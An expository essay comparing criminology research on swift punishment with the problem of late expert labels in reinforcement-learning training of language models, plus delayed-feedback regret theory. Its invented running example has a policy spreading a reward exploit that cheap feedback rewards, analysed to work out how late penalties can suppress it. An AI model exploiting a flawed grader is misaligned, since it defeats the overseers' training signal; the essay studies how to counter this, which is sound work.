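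The study covers only people who had already received a ticket, so it can't show whether faster tickets would deter drivers who have never had one. The fines were also small. Most tickets took several days to reach the driver after the office sent them, so even the fastest were slow by the standards of the animal experiments. Police in Dubai and Abu Dhabi have tested text messages that tell drivers about an offence within minutes. A trial of those messages would be a better test of association, though they could distract people who are still driving.

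### Slower courts in Denmark

Court delays involve heavier penalties, but slow cases tend to differ from fast ones. They may be more complicated, or involve people who refuse to cooperate with the police. Andersen therefore used delays caused by Denmark's 2007 reorganisation, which merged 54 police districts into 12 and 82 courts into 24. The average time from charge to judgment rose from about six months before the reform to ten months in early 2008.

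Andersen followed 98,449 people charged between 2005 and 2008. Two people with similar cases could wait different lengths of time only because one was charged in 2005 and the other in 2007, so Andersen estimated the effect of the part of each delay that could be predicted from the charge date. Most cases ended in a fine, and fewer than one in five ended in prison.

People whose cases took longer committed fewer crimes in the first two years, when most of them were still waiting for judgment. After five years, the delays had made no difference to the share of people with a new conviction, but reoffenders whose cases had taken longer had committed more crimes.

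The early drop is hard to attribute to dread alone. Someone with a case pending might behave well because waiting is stressful, because the police are watching more closely, or because a second charge could hurt them in the first case. Abramovaite and colleagues also assume in their model that a person awaiting trial is more likely to be caught for another offence. Delay would then weaken the first penalty but raise the risk of a second.

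Andersen calls the estimates "highly suggestive" and does not claim a clean causal effect. The reform also moved about 12,000 employees and changed how the police worked, and these or other changes in those years could have affected reoffending. Andersen found no effect for two offences whose cases had not slowed down, drug trafficking and fraud against unemployment insurance funds. That makes a general change in crime or policing a less likely explanation, though a change that affected only the offences whose cases did slow down could still be responsible.

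In an earlier study by Andersen, very young Danish men who went to prison sooner after conviction reoffended more, the opposite of what advocates of speed would expect. But they were also younger when they entered prison, and being there at 18 may do more damage than being there at 19. Changing how soon a long punishment starts also changes the age at which someone serves it, so even a good natural experiment may not isolate deterrence.

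### Faster procedure in the Czech Republic

A Czech reform let police and prosecutors use a simplified fast-track procedure for less serious offences. Districts varied widely in how much they used it, and Dušek (2015), in *Time to punishment*, used those differences to estimate its effect on crime. The approach works if crime would otherwise have followed similar trends across districts and offences, regardless of how much the procedure was used. Dušek and Traxler describe the effects on burglary and embezzlement as weak.

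In *The Effects of a Simpler Criminal Procedure on Criminal Case Outcomes*, Dušek estimates that the procedure shortened the police and prosecutor phase for petty offences by an average of 27 days and raised the probability of a charge by six percentage points. A drop in crime could therefore come from the greater certainty of being charged rather than from speed. Both changes should deter crime, so a weak combined effect suggests that 27 days made little difference.

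Dušek also considers a second way the reform could affect crime rates, which is that the police may have redirected their effort. An officer who spends less time on each file can look for more offences. If officers concentrate on offences that are easy to process, the recorded numbers may rise even if fewer people commit them. Police might meanwhile spend less time on burglaries, or more if they put the saved hours into investigations. The reform's effect on crime rates therefore isn't a clean measure of how much people care about delay.

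### Waiting times in England and Wales

Abramovaite and colleagues modelled speed, certainty and severity together, using data on 41 police areas from 1994 to 2008. They measured speed as the average number of days from an offence to the end of the court case, certainty as the share of offences the police solved, and severity as the average prison sentence. They tested whether changes in these measures predicted an area's crime rate the following year.

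| Effect of a 1% increase the year before | Theft | Burglary | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting time | +0.07%* | +0.05% | +0.01% |
| Detection rate | −0.22%* | −0.15%* | +0.05% |
| Average sentence | −0.03% | −0.19%* | +0.02% |

An asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level. The average wait for theft was 104 days, so cutting it by ten days would reduce theft by about 0.7%. In a second model, which tries to correct for the effect of crime on detection, the estimated effect of waiting is slightly lower, at 0.05%, and significant only at the 10% level.

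The effect of delay is roughly as large as discounting predicts, perhaps a little larger. With a wait of 104 days and the Italian discount rate, a 1% longer wait should reduce the expected penalty by about 0.09%, so it should matter about a tenth as much as a 1% fall in the probability of punishment. In the English data, it matters between a sixth and a third as much as a 1% fall in detection, but the estimates for waiting time are too imprecise to attribute the difference to anything beyond discounting.

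The main confound is that crime can slow the courts, because more theft means more cases and longer queues. Using the previous year's waiting time helps, but an area with a rising crime problem could have long queues one year and more theft the next without the queues causing the theft. Abramovaite and colleagues adjusted for lasting differences between areas and for national changes, and they argue that waits vary largely for reasons unrelated to crime, such as court administration and absent witnesses. That is plausible for much of the variation, but their second model corrects only the detection rate and does not make waiting times random.

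The older field studies they review are just as mixed. One found no sign that quicker executions deterred homicide in the United States, and another found no effect of swifter punishment on drink-drivers in New York State. In Dallas, people arrested sooner after an offence reoffended less, but the benefit shrank after 30 days. The Dallas result has the same problem as any comparison of fast and slow cases, because offenders the police find quickly may differ from those who are harder to find.

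### What this means for the reasons speed might matter

Most of these studies could easily have missed discounting at the rate estimated for Italian offenders, which takes about 7% off the weight of a penalty after three months. Few of the samples were large enough to detect so small a change. The speeding study is evidence against much steeper discounting, at least among drivers. To explain HOPE's results, the simple formula needs a discount rate of 31% a month. If drivers discounted penalties that steeply and expected later tickets to be as slow as the first, a three-month wait would have cut the weight of a fine by about two-thirds, and late tickets should have been noticeably less effective. Probationers with drug problems may be more impatient than drivers, but nobody has tested them by changing only the delay.

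The evidence for association comes almost entirely from delays of seconds. When punishment comes days later, with an explanation, there is little evidence that a shorter wait teaches people more. A punishment as fast as South Dakota's might still benefit from association. HOPE's hearings probably come too late for that, although an arrest immediately after a failed test might not.

Perceived certainty fits more of the results, but it means that speed can help or hurt. Czech drivers who got prompt tickets seem to have expected stricter enforcement and paid more often, while Viennese students who got prompt news learned that audits were rare and paid less. If an authority punishes 15% of offences and reports every outcome immediately, 85% of offenders quickly learn that they escaped punishment. In Honolulu, by contrast, about two-thirds of recorded violations led to a sanction. Faster responses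 should therefore help most in a programme that already punishes most of the violations it finds. A court that rarely punishes anyone might need to punish more often before it tries to become faster.

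## What a late penalty does to a policy that has changed

People may discount a late punishment, dread it, or forget what it was for. But a training program computes an update from an expert's label in the same way whether the label took an hour or a week, so the effect of a delay depends on how the policy has changed in the meantime. An ordinary penalty is too weak if an exploit has spread, and too strong if the exploit has nearly disappeared, in which case it can distort answers the expert had no complaint about.

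### An exploit that spreads while the experts work

An invented example, used from here on, shows how large the problem can get. A policy uses an exploit in 1% of its outputs. Cheap feedback rewards the exploit, and each update adds 0.05 to its log-odds, the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of everything else. After $n$ updates, the exploit's share of the outputs is

$$p_n=\frac{1}{1+99\,e^{-0.05n}}.$$

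The policy then uses the exploit in 11% of its outputs after 50 updates, 60% after 100 and 99.6% after 200. At five minutes an update, 100 updates take a little over eight hours. If experts receive the first batch in the evening and return it the next morning, their labels describe a policy that used the exploit in 1% of its outputs, but the trainer has to apply them to one that uses it in 60%.

Most methods of training a policy start from the policy gradient, the direction in which to change the parameters $\theta$ so that the average score rises. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give the usual estimate. For a batch of $N$ outputs $y_i$ it is

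$$\hat g=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i).$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y)$ is the policy's probability of producing $y$, and the advantage $A_i$ is how much better the output scored than expected. The gradient of the log-probability points in the direction that makes the output more likely, so a negative advantage makes it less likely.

This estimate is correct only if the current policy produced the batch. If an earlier policy $\mu$ produced it, the trainer has to multiply each term by the importance weight

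$$w_i=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i)}{\mu(y_i)}.$$

An output that turned up in the old batch with probability $\mu$ then counts, on average, $\mu\times\pi_\theta/\mu=\pi_\theta$, as it would in a fresh batch.

Suppose the expert scores every exploit −1 and everything else 0, and the current policy produces exploits with probability $p$. Raising the exploit's log-odds by a small amount raises its log-probability by $1-p$ times that amount. Exploits make up a share $p$ of a fresh batch, so the average push on the log-odds is $-p(1-p)$, or −0.24 when $p$ is 60%. They make up only 1% of the old batch, so the push there is −0.004. Giving each old exploit its correct weight, 0.60/0.01 = 60, restores the −0.24.

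Without the weight, the late penalty hardly slows the exploit down. Suppose the trainer sets a penalty that would exactly cancel the cheap feedback's 0.05 per update if the labels were fresh. With the old batch and no weights, it cancels only about 0.0008 per update.

Weights can't rescue a penalty that comes very late. After 200 updates, $p(1-p)$ is only 0.0045, so even fresh labels with the same step size would cancel less than a fiftieth of the cheap feedback's push. The policy gradient works by comparing outputs, and when 996 outputs in 1,000 are exploits there is almost nothing better in the batch to shift probability towards. (The same formula applies to the cheap scores, so the constant 0.05 is a simplification. Under a plain policy gradient, the exploit would spread slowly at first, fastest at 50%, and slowly again near the end.)

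### Few audited exploits, each with a large weight

The weight of 60 makes the penalty right on average but very noisy. If experts audit 1% of outputs, an old batch of 1,000 contains ten exploits, of which an average of 0.1 are audited. A fresh batch contains 600 exploits, of which an average of six are audited. About 90% of old batches therefore produce no penalty, compared with about one fresh batch in 400. When an old batch does contain an audited exploit, the penalty is about ten times as large as the average fresh batch would produce.

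Multiplying a late penalty by 60 is much like Bentham's advice to make up for a slow punishment with a heavier one. Its drawback is similar to that of severe but rare punishments, because the outcome depends on whether the expert happened to look at one of the ten exploits.

Statisticians summarise this loss of information as an effective sample size, usually calculated as

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

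*Effective Sample Size for Importance Sampling based on discrepancy measures* (2016) explains effective sample size as the number of independent draws from the current distribution that would give an equally precise estimate. After 100 updates, the old batch has ten exploits with weight 60 and 990 other outputs with weight 0.404. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 36,150, so the effective sample size is 1,000²/36,150, or about 28, which is 2.8% of the batch.

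| Label delay | Exploit's share now | Weight of an old exploit | Weight of any other old output | Fresh outputs worth as much as 1,000 old ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 updates | 1% | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 50 updates | 11% | 11 | 0.90 | 500 |
| 100 updates | 60% | 60 | 0.40 | 28 |
| 200 updates | 99.6% | 99.6 | 0.005 | 10 |

Half of the information survives the first 50 updates, but nearly all of the rest is lost in the next 50. By the 200th update, the effective sample size is the number of exploits in the old batch, because the other 990 outputs have almost no weight. A trainer with slow experts might therefore gain a lot by cutting a delay from 100 updates to 50, but very little by cutting it from 200 to 150.

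The formula is only a rough guide because, according to *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015), it ignores what the trainer is trying to estimate, which can introduce a substantial error. Here, the formula implies that 36 old batches are worth one fresh batch. But only audited exploits carry the penalty, and it would take 60 old batches to collect as many of those as one fresh batch provides.

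Still, a falling effective sample size is a useful warning, and it can be computed without expert labels. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) tracks it during language-model training on stale data and attributes collapse to updates dominated by a few heavily weighted outputs. A few outputs can dominate because the weights, as *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026) points out, can't fall below zero but have no upper limit.

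An exploit that appeared only after the policy produced the batch is a harder case. The old batch contains no examples of it, so the expert can't label it and reweighting the batch can't make up for its absence.

### When the policy has already dropped the exploit

In the reverse case, the policy used the exploit in 60% of its outputs when it produced the batch, but uses it in only 1% by the time the labels arrive. Perhaps an earlier audit caught the exploit, or the trainer fixed the automatic grader.

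The old batch is full of exploits that the current policy hardly ever produces, so the correct weight for each is now 0.01/0.60, or 1/60. Without the weight, the average push on the log-odds is −0.6 × 0.99 = −0.594, when it should be −0.0099.

The uncorrected push also doesn't fade as the exploit disappears. The correct push, $-p(1-p)$, shrinks to zero as $p$ does, but the uncorrected push, $-0.6(1-p)$, grows slightly, because lowering the log-odds of a rare output by one still lowers its log-probability by almost one. If similar labels keep arriving for 50 updates and the trainer uses a step size of 0.5, the exploit's share falls from 1% to about 0.8% with correct weights, and to about three in a billion without them.

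Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, describe the same problem in terms of what the uncorrected update maximises. If rewards are +1 or −1, it maximises

$$\sum_{y\in T^+}\mu(y)\log\pi_\theta(y)-\sum_{y\in T^-}\mu(y)\log\pi_\theta(y),$$

where $T^+$ and $T^-$ are the rewarded and penalised outputs. The first sum can't exceed zero, but the second part has no upper bound. A trainer can always increase it by making some penalised output even less likely, so training never reaches a point where the penalty is satisfied. Training on fresh outputs avoids this, because an output that has become very unlikely seldom appears in a fresh batch, and the penalties stop by themselves.

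With correct weights, however, the old batch is better evidence about the exploit than a fresh one. It contains six audited exploits on average, each with a small weight, whereas a fresh batch from the current policy would contain 0.1. The usual formula for effective sample size does not account for this, and gives the old batch a value of about 410, less than half its real size. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018) says the formula's most damaging feature is that it always treats weighting as a loss, even though weighted samples can sometimes be more precise than ordinary ones. Labels on an exploit that has since declined are therefore worth keeping if the trainer weights them.

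### Where the freed probability goes

An excessive penalty can do harm because a language model chooses among many outputs, and penalizing one changes the probabilities of all the others. If the policy could produce only two outputs, the excess would do little harm, because it would only make an exploit far rarer than necessary.

A language model gives each possible next token a number called a logit, $z_k$, and converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, $\pi_k=e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. To keep the example simple, treat each whole answer as a single token. If the trainer lowers the log-probability of output $y$ with a step of size $\eta$, the logits change by

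$$\Delta z_y=-\eta(1-\pi_y),\qquad \Delta z_k=\eta\,\pi_k\quad\text{for every other }k.$$

Every other logit rises in proportion to its output's current probability, so the most likely of these outputs gets the largest boost. Because the probabilities must add up to one, an output whose logit rises only slightly loses probability to one whose logit rises a lot.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the "squeezing effect". They prove for a simple softmax model that the penalised output becomes less likely and the most likely alternative becomes more likely. Among the remaining outputs, likely ones generally gain probability and unlikely ones lose it, though this is not guaranteed. The effect is worse when the policy already strongly prefers one output, and when the penalised output is already unlikely. A late, uncorrected penalty produces the second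 condition.

Suppose the policy now produces the exploit 1% of the time, a vague stock answer 59% of the time, a careful answer 30% of the time and each of ten other good answers 1% of the time. The trainer applies labels from when 60% of outputs were exploits, again with a step size of 0.5.

| Output | Before | After 1 uncorrected update | After 10 uncorrected updates | After 10 correctly weighted updates |
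|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 1% | 0.65% | 0.009% | 0.93% |
| Stock answer | 59% | 61.8% | 88.4% | 59.5% |
| Careful answer | 30% | 28.8% | 9.9% | 29.8% |
| Ten other good answers, together | 10% | 8.8% | 1.7% | 9.8% |

The stock answer gained 29 percentage points, of which only one came from the exploit and 28 came from good answers that no expert had criticised. If the most likely answer had instead been the careful one, the policy would mainly have lost variety. If it had been a second exploit, the late penalty on the first would have made the second more common.

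The correctly weighted penalty also shifts probability towards the stock answer, but only slightly. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the formula for a penalty on the probability rather than its logarithm. Under that penalty, the boost to each alternative $k$ is proportional to $\pi_y\pi_k$, so squeezing fades as the penalised output $y$ becomes rare. An importance weight has the same effect because it restores the factor $\pi_y$ that the penalty on the logarithm lacks.

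These numbers exaggerate the effect in practice because the steps are large, no good answer receives a reward, and each logit can move freely, whereas in a real model the same parameters affect many outputs at once. Ren and Sutherland warn that the effect becomes more complicated under realistic conditions. Shared parameters can also cause harm. In their experiments, penalising an answer also made rewordings of it less likely, so a penalty on confident wrong answers could plausibly suppress some confident right ones.

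Ren and Sutherland looked for squeezing in small language models (up to 2.8 billion parameters) during direct preference optimization, or DPO. This method trains on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. When both answers were written in advance, the log-probability of both fell during training, as did that of every other response the researchers tracked. The lost probability went to the output that was already most likely under the model. Over eight passes through the data, the log-probability of the sequence made from the most likely token at each position rose from −113 to −63. By comparison, the log-probability of the preferred answers rose from −130 to −90 when they trained a model directly on those answers.

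Ren and Sutherland's remedy is to train the model on the rejected answers first, so that those answers are no longer unlikely when the penalty is applied. Models trained this way won 65% to 69% of comparisons with ChatGPT as the judge, and 52% to 60% with Claude. The method may be reasonable when the rejected answer is only the worse of two decent ones, but it would be a strange way to treat an exploit, because the trainer would first have to teach the policy to cheat.

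*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reduces the penalty when the output is already in the extreme tail of the distribution, which seems better suited to audits. *SPS* (2026) reports squeezing in reinforcement learning, so the problem isn't limited to DPO.

### Truncated weights

The exact importance weight handles both cases, but it can be 60 or far larger, and trainers rarely use it unmodified. The usual modifications differ greatly in how much weight they would give a late penalty for an old exploit.

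| Method | Exploit rose from 1% to 60% | Exploit fell from 60% to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Exact importance weight | 60 | 1/60 |
| No correction | 1 | 1 |
| Weight truncated at 1 | 1 | 1/60 |
| PPO clipping | 60 | 0 |
| Dual-clip PPO with a cap of 3 | 0 | 0 |

Truncation replaces any weight above a chosen cap with the cap. *IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) applied it in a system where many copies of a policy play games and send their results to a central learner. The learner keeps updating while the copies play, so their results are several updates old when they arrive. The correction, V-trace, uses the weight $\min(\bar\rho,\ \pi_\theta/\mu)$, where $\bar\rho$ is the cap.

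V-trace scored higher than no correction on all five game tasks tested. The gap was sometimes large, at 229 against 95 on one task, and it widened on most tasks when the researchers mixed in older data. They tried caps of 1, 10 and 100, and 1 worked best. But a lag of several updates seldom produces weights as large as 60, so this result doesn't show that a cap of 1 suits expert labels that arrive 100 updates late.

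In the invented example, a cap of 1 cuts the penalty on the spreading exploit to a sixtieth of its proper size, the same as no correction. A cap of 10 leaves a sixth. V-trace also estimates how well the policy performs, and Espeholt and colleagues show that the cap makes this estimate apply to a policy between the old one and the current one, with probabilities proportional to $\min(\bar\rho\,\mu,\ \pi_\theta)$. Here the exploit gets min(0.01, 0.60) = 0.01 and everything else gets min(0.99, 0.40) = 0.40. The learner therefore evaluates a policy that uses the exploit in 0.01/0.41, or 2.4%, of its outputs, while the current policy uses it in 60%. With a cap of 10, the evaluated policy would use it in 20%.

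Truncation, usually described as accepting some bias in exchange for less variance, works poorly for this penalty because every old exploit has the same weight. Capping that weight shrinks the penalty and its random variation by the same factor, and nine batches in ten still contain no audited exploit. A cap does limit the damage from a single mistaken label, but so would a smaller step size for the expert penalties.

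Truncation makes no difference for the exploit that has declined, because its weight of 1/60 is already below the cap of 1. Le Roux and colleagues built their method on this. It gives penalised outputs a weight between 0 and 1, and rewarded outputs always get a weight of 1 so that good answers that are still rare can spread quickly. They argue that a penalty's weight must be able to fall to zero, because any minimum above zero eventually breaks the model, just as the uncorrected penalty does. Their method should therefore prevent overshoot, but it would be as slow as V-trace with a cap of 1 to stop an exploit that has spread.

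### Clipping

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the method that Schulman and colleagues introduced, changes the objective instead. Let $r$ be the same ratio as the importance weight. For each output, the trainer maximises

$$\min\!\big(rA,\ \operatorname{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big),$$

where the clip function moves $r$ to the nearer limit if it lies outside the range, and $\epsilon$ is often 0.2.

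For a penalised output, $A$ is negative, so the minimum is the term with the larger ratio, clipped or unclipped. If $r$ is below 0.8, the objective is fixed at $0.8A$ and the gradient is zero. If $r$ is above 1.2, the objective is $rA$, and its gradient has the full weight $r$. This asymmetry is deliberate, because a penalised output that has already become less likely doesn't need to be reduced further, while one that has become more likely still needs correcting.

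Clipping worked well in the setting that Schulman and colleagues tested, where the policy generates a batch, trains on it for a few passes and then generates another. On seven simulated robot tasks, the average score was 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without any limit, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result on each task. The ratio for a penalised output seldom gets very large there, because the output's own penalty is the main influence on its probability. But when labels arrive late, cheap feedback has had 100 updates to raise the exploit's probability before the penalty, so the first ratio that the trainer computes may be 60.

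PPO then applies the exact weight, with all its noise. In the opposite case the ratio is 1/60, far below 0.8, and the label has no effect on PPO's update. This prevents the overshoot in the example, but it also discards the six audited exploits that could have supplied a small, accurate penalty.

The lower limit also slows down penalties that arrive on time. A fresh penalty on an exploit with a 60% share stops working once the share falls to 48%, and the trainer then needs a new batch. If every round stopped exactly at the limit, getting the share below 1% would take 19 rounds. But *BAPO* (2025) reports that loosening the limit for penalised tokens lowered performance and made the policy's outputs lose variety faster, much as one would expect from squeezing.

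Clipping also doesn't guarantee that the whole policy stays close to the old one. *Stale but Stable* (2026) stresses that the clip applies only to the output in the batch. In the earlier table, it would respond to the fall in the exploit's probability but not to the rise in the stock answer's.

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran into the missing upper limit while training a program to play the video game *Honor of Kings*. Their data came from many versions of the policy, some of them very different from the current one, and a penalised action with a huge ratio could throw the policy off course. Their "dual-clip" version of PPO adds a second limit for negative advantages,

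$$\max\!\big(\min(rA,\ \operatorname{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A),\ cA\big),$$

with a constant $c$ greater than one.

When the weight exceeds $c$, the dual-clip PPO objective is constant, so its gradient is zero. With $c=3$, an old exploit stops receiving any penalty once its share passes 3%, which happens after 23 updates, or just under two hours at five minutes each. The experts' penalties on this exploit would therefore have no effect in either version of the example. For game data that may be a sensible precaution, since a few bad actions with very large ratios matter little among millions. For expert audits it removes the penalty from the exploits that have spread the most. A trainer who wants to limit the weight without losing the label can instead truncate the weight itself at 3, which leaves a twentieth of the proper penalty.

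Part of the difficulty is that a single ratio measures both how far the policy moved before the current update and how far it moves during it. *AsyncWebRL* (2026), which trains programs to use websites, separates the two and applies the clip only to the second, which roughly halved the share of clipped data. With late labels, a trainer could use a truncated weight for the 100 updates that have already happened and keep the clip for the current step. The declining exploit would then get its weight of 1/60 instead of zero, but the spreading one would still get a penalty that is either noisy or too small, depending on the cap.

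### Answers with many tokens

So far each answer has counted as a single token. The importance weight of a real answer is the product of its tokens' weights, so small changes compound quickly. A 300-token answer has a weight of about 380 if each token has become 2% more likely, and about 0.002 if each has become 2% less likely.

Many methods avoid such extreme numbers by weighting each token by its own ratio alone. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) shows that this is an approximation. The exact gradient weights each token by the product of its own ratio and those of all earlier tokens, because the current policy has to produce the earlier tokens before it can produce this one.

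Suppose every exploit in the invented example begins with the word "Definitely", and once the policy has written that word, it continues with the same probabilities as before. When the exploit's probability falls from 60% to 1%, the first token's ratio is 1/60 and every later token's ratio is 1. Token-level PPO ignores the first token and penalises the others at full strength, which is sixty times too heavy. Those later words also appear in good answers, and because the parameters are shared, the penalty can affect them there too.

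In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) found this pattern in models trained on mathematics problems with very stale data and loose clipping. Training collapsed even when they removed penalties from the tokens whose ratios had become tiny, but it stayed stable when they removed penalties from the tokens that came after. Their default rule drops an entire penalised answer once any token in it has become less than about a ten-thousandth as likely as it was. That rule would not yet apply in the "Definitely" example, where the ratio, 1/60, is far above the threshold.

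## How much delay costs a learner in theory

In the invented example, cheap feedback kept changing the policy while the experts worked. Theorists mostly study a simpler learner that gets only late results, and they work out how much reward it can lose by waiting for them. The loss is small and happens only once if the environment stays the same, but if the environment can change, the loss keeps growing, though more slowly than the number of decisions.

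In the standard setup, a learner chooses one of $K$ actions in each of $T$ rounds, and every action has a loss between 0 and 1. The learner sees only the loss of the action it chose, $d$ rounds later. Regret is its total loss minus that of the single action that would have been best over all the rounds:

$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(a_t)-\min_a\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(a).$$

For expert audits, a round can stand for one update, so that $d$ is the label delay.

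### When the environment stays the same

Suppose that each action has a fixed average reward. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, take any algorithm designed for immediate results and put a set of queues around it, one for each action. Late results go into the queue for their action. When the algorithm asks for an action whose queue has a result in it, it gets that result at once. Otherwise the learner keeps taking that action until a result for it arrives. This works because one result for an action is as informative as any other, however old it is. The expected regret is then at most

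$$\mathbb E[R_T^{0}]+\sum_i\Delta_i\,\mathbb E[G_i],$$

where $R_T^0$ is the algorithm's regret without delay, $\Delta_i$ is how much worse action $i$ is than the best one, and $G_i$ is the largest number of results for action $i$ that are outstanding at any time. With a constant delay, $G_i$ can't exceed $d$. A bad action therefore costs the learner at most $d$ extra tries, much as a driver might speed on ten more trips before the first ticket arrives.

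For a delayed version of UCB1, a standard algorithm that chooses the action with the most optimistic plausible estimate, Joulani and colleagues give the bound with its constants:

$$\sum_{i:\Delta_i>0}\left[\frac{8\ln T}{\Delta_i}+3.5\,\Delta_i\right]+\sum_i\Delta_i\,\mathbb E[G_i].$$

With two actions whose average rewards differ by 0.1, the regret over a million rounds is at most 1,106 when feedback is immediate. Delaying feedback by 1,000 rounds adds at most 100 to the regret.

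Expert audits seem to fit this favourable case, because an expert's opinion of a particular answer shouldn't change as the policy does. In the invented example, the exploit takes up the equivalent of about 18 updates' output during a delay of 100 updates. That is far more than the one update's output it would have taken up if it had stayed at 1% of output, but still within the limit of 100. The theoretical learner would drop the exploit once it had enough labels, but a policy that also follows cheap feedback might not.

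The result also requires the delay to be unrelated to the verdict. Suppose experts approve a good answer within an hour but need a week to confirm a subtle error. For the first week nearly all the labels will be approvals, and the learner will overestimate how good its answers are.

### When rewards can change

In the harder version, the losses can change arbitrarily from round to round. Theorists call this version adversarial, even when nobody is trying to harm the learner.

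Suppose there are two actions and a delay of 1,000 rounds. At the start of every block of 1,000 rounds, a coin toss decides which action has a loss of 0 and which has a loss of 1. No result from a block arrives until the block is over, so the learner can only guess. A million rounds contain 1,000 blocks. By luck, one of the actions will be the right choice in more than half of them, about 512.6 on average. The learner will be right in 500 on average, so its expected regret is about 12,600. If the coin toss happened every round and the results came immediately, the same calculation would give about 400. The delay multiplies the unavoidable regret by the square root of 1,000.

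Joulani and colleagues handle changing losses by running $d+1$ copies of an algorithm in rotation, so that each copy has its last result before it acts again. For bandit problems, where the learner sees only the loss of its own action, this gives regret of order $\sqrt{(d+1)KT}$. Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and colleagues (2016), in *Delay and Cooperation in Nonstochastic Bandits*, show that a single copy can do better. They put the best achievable regret, ignoring logarithmic factors, at the order of

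$$\sqrt{(K+d)\,T}.$$

With 100 actions and a delay of 100 rounds, this is about a seventh of the regret from running separate copies. The regret now depends on the sum of the number of actions and the delay instead of their product, so having more actions doesn't increase the regret that each round of delay adds.

Thune, Cesa-Bianchi and Seldin (2019), in *Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandits with Unrestricted Delays*, allow the delay to vary. If $D$ is the sum of all the delays, and the learner knows $T$ and $D$ and the longest delay isn't too large, its regret is at most

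$$2\sqrt{\left(\frac{e}{2}KT+D\right)\ln K}.$$

The table compares this with the UCB1 bound for two actions and a million rounds.

| Delay in rounds | Fixed rewards, 0.1 apart | Changing losses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,106 | 2,745 |
| 100 | 1,116 | 16,876 |
| 1,000 | 1,206 | 52,727 |
| 10,000 | 2,106 | 166,534 |

These are upper limits, and a real learner may do much better. The two columns describe different problems, so they are more comparable in how they grow than in their size. A delay of 1,000 rounds raises the first limit by 9% and makes the second 19 times as large. Even so, a regret of 52,727 is about 5% of the rounds, and that share falls as the learner continues.

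A few extremely late results can make the second bound much worse, because a longer maximum delay forces the learner to take smaller steps. Thune and colleagues avoid this by ignoring any result that takes longer than a chosen limit. If 100 results in a million would never arrive, ignoring them adds at most 100 to the regret. But Thune and colleagues assume that the delay doesn't depend on the action. If experts take longest to judge the most sophisticated exploits, ignoring late labels will discard the most useful ones.

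The same pattern holds when the right action depends on the situation, as the right answer depends on the question. *Regret Bounds for Adversarial Contextual Bandits with General Function Approximation* (Levy, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound of order $\sqrt{KT\log|\Pi|}+\sqrt{D\log|\Pi|}$ for a learner that chooses among a finite set of policies $\Pi$. The paper's version for richer models assumes that results arrive in the order of the rounds. Expert audits may well break this assumption, because a team can finish an easy audit before an older, harder one.

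### Small steps while the results are pending

The proof by Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues depends on limiting how far the learner can move before it gets its results. They make the steps small enough that no action's probability grows by more than a factor of $1+1/d$ in a round, so over $d$ rounds it can grow by a factor of at most $e$, or about 2.7. *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (2026) makes the same idea explicit for a broader class of problems. It splits the regret into the part a learner would have without delay and a part that measures how far its predictions drift.

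In the invented example, the exploit's probability grows by a factor of 60 in 100 updates, so these guarantees don't cover it. To stay within the limit, the trainer could let cheap feedback add only about 0.01 to the exploit's log-odds per update, instead of 0.05. The exploit's probability would then reach 2.7% instead of 60% before the first labels came back. But the smaller steps would also slow the learning of any good behaviour from the cheap feedback.

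### Decisions in sequence

A learner that makes several decisions before it gets a result also has to work out where each one leads. Howson, Pike-Burke and Filippi (2021), in *Optimism and Delays in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, study episodes of $H$ steps in an environment with $S$ states and $A$ actions, where the rules stay the same and the record of each episode arrives late. They consider a learner that updates its policy only when the number of observations of some action, in some state and at some step, has grown by a fraction $1/\alpha$. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, its regret is at most

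$$\left(1+\frac1\alpha\right)R^{0}+\frac{H^2SA\,\mathbb E[\tau]}{\log(1+1/\alpha)},$$

where $R^0$ is the bound without delay and $\mathbb E[\tau]$ is the average delay in episodes. As in the simpler problem, the cost of delay doesn't grow with the number of episodes.

Howson and colleagues tested this on chains of up to 30 states, where the learner has to keep moving right to reach the only reward, with average delays of up to 500 episodes. The extra regret rose linearly with the average delay, as the theory predicts. But the bound is a poor guide to how often to update. A larger $\alpha$ means more frequent updates, and the bound's delay term is about 70 times as large at $\alpha=100$ as at $\alpha=1$, which suggests waiting for a lot of new data before each update. In the experiments, the extra regret from delay fell as updates became more frequent, and the learner did best when it used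 each result as soon as it arrived.

Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Sotnikov (2023), in *Delay-Adapted Policy Optimization and Improved Regret for Adversarial MDP*, let the losses change between episodes. They study policy optimization, the family of methods that includes PPO. For $N$ episodes and a total delay of $D$, their bound, ignoring logarithmic factors, is of order

$$H^3S\sqrt{AN}+H^3\sqrt D.$$

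The delay term doesn't contain the number of states or actions. The previous bound for policy optimization grew as $(N+D)^{2/3}$. For a million episodes with a delay of 1,000 each, the total delay $D$ is a billion and the previous bound comes to about a million, which doesn't rule out the learner losing everything. In the new bound, $\sqrt D$ is about 32,000, before multiplying by $H^3$.

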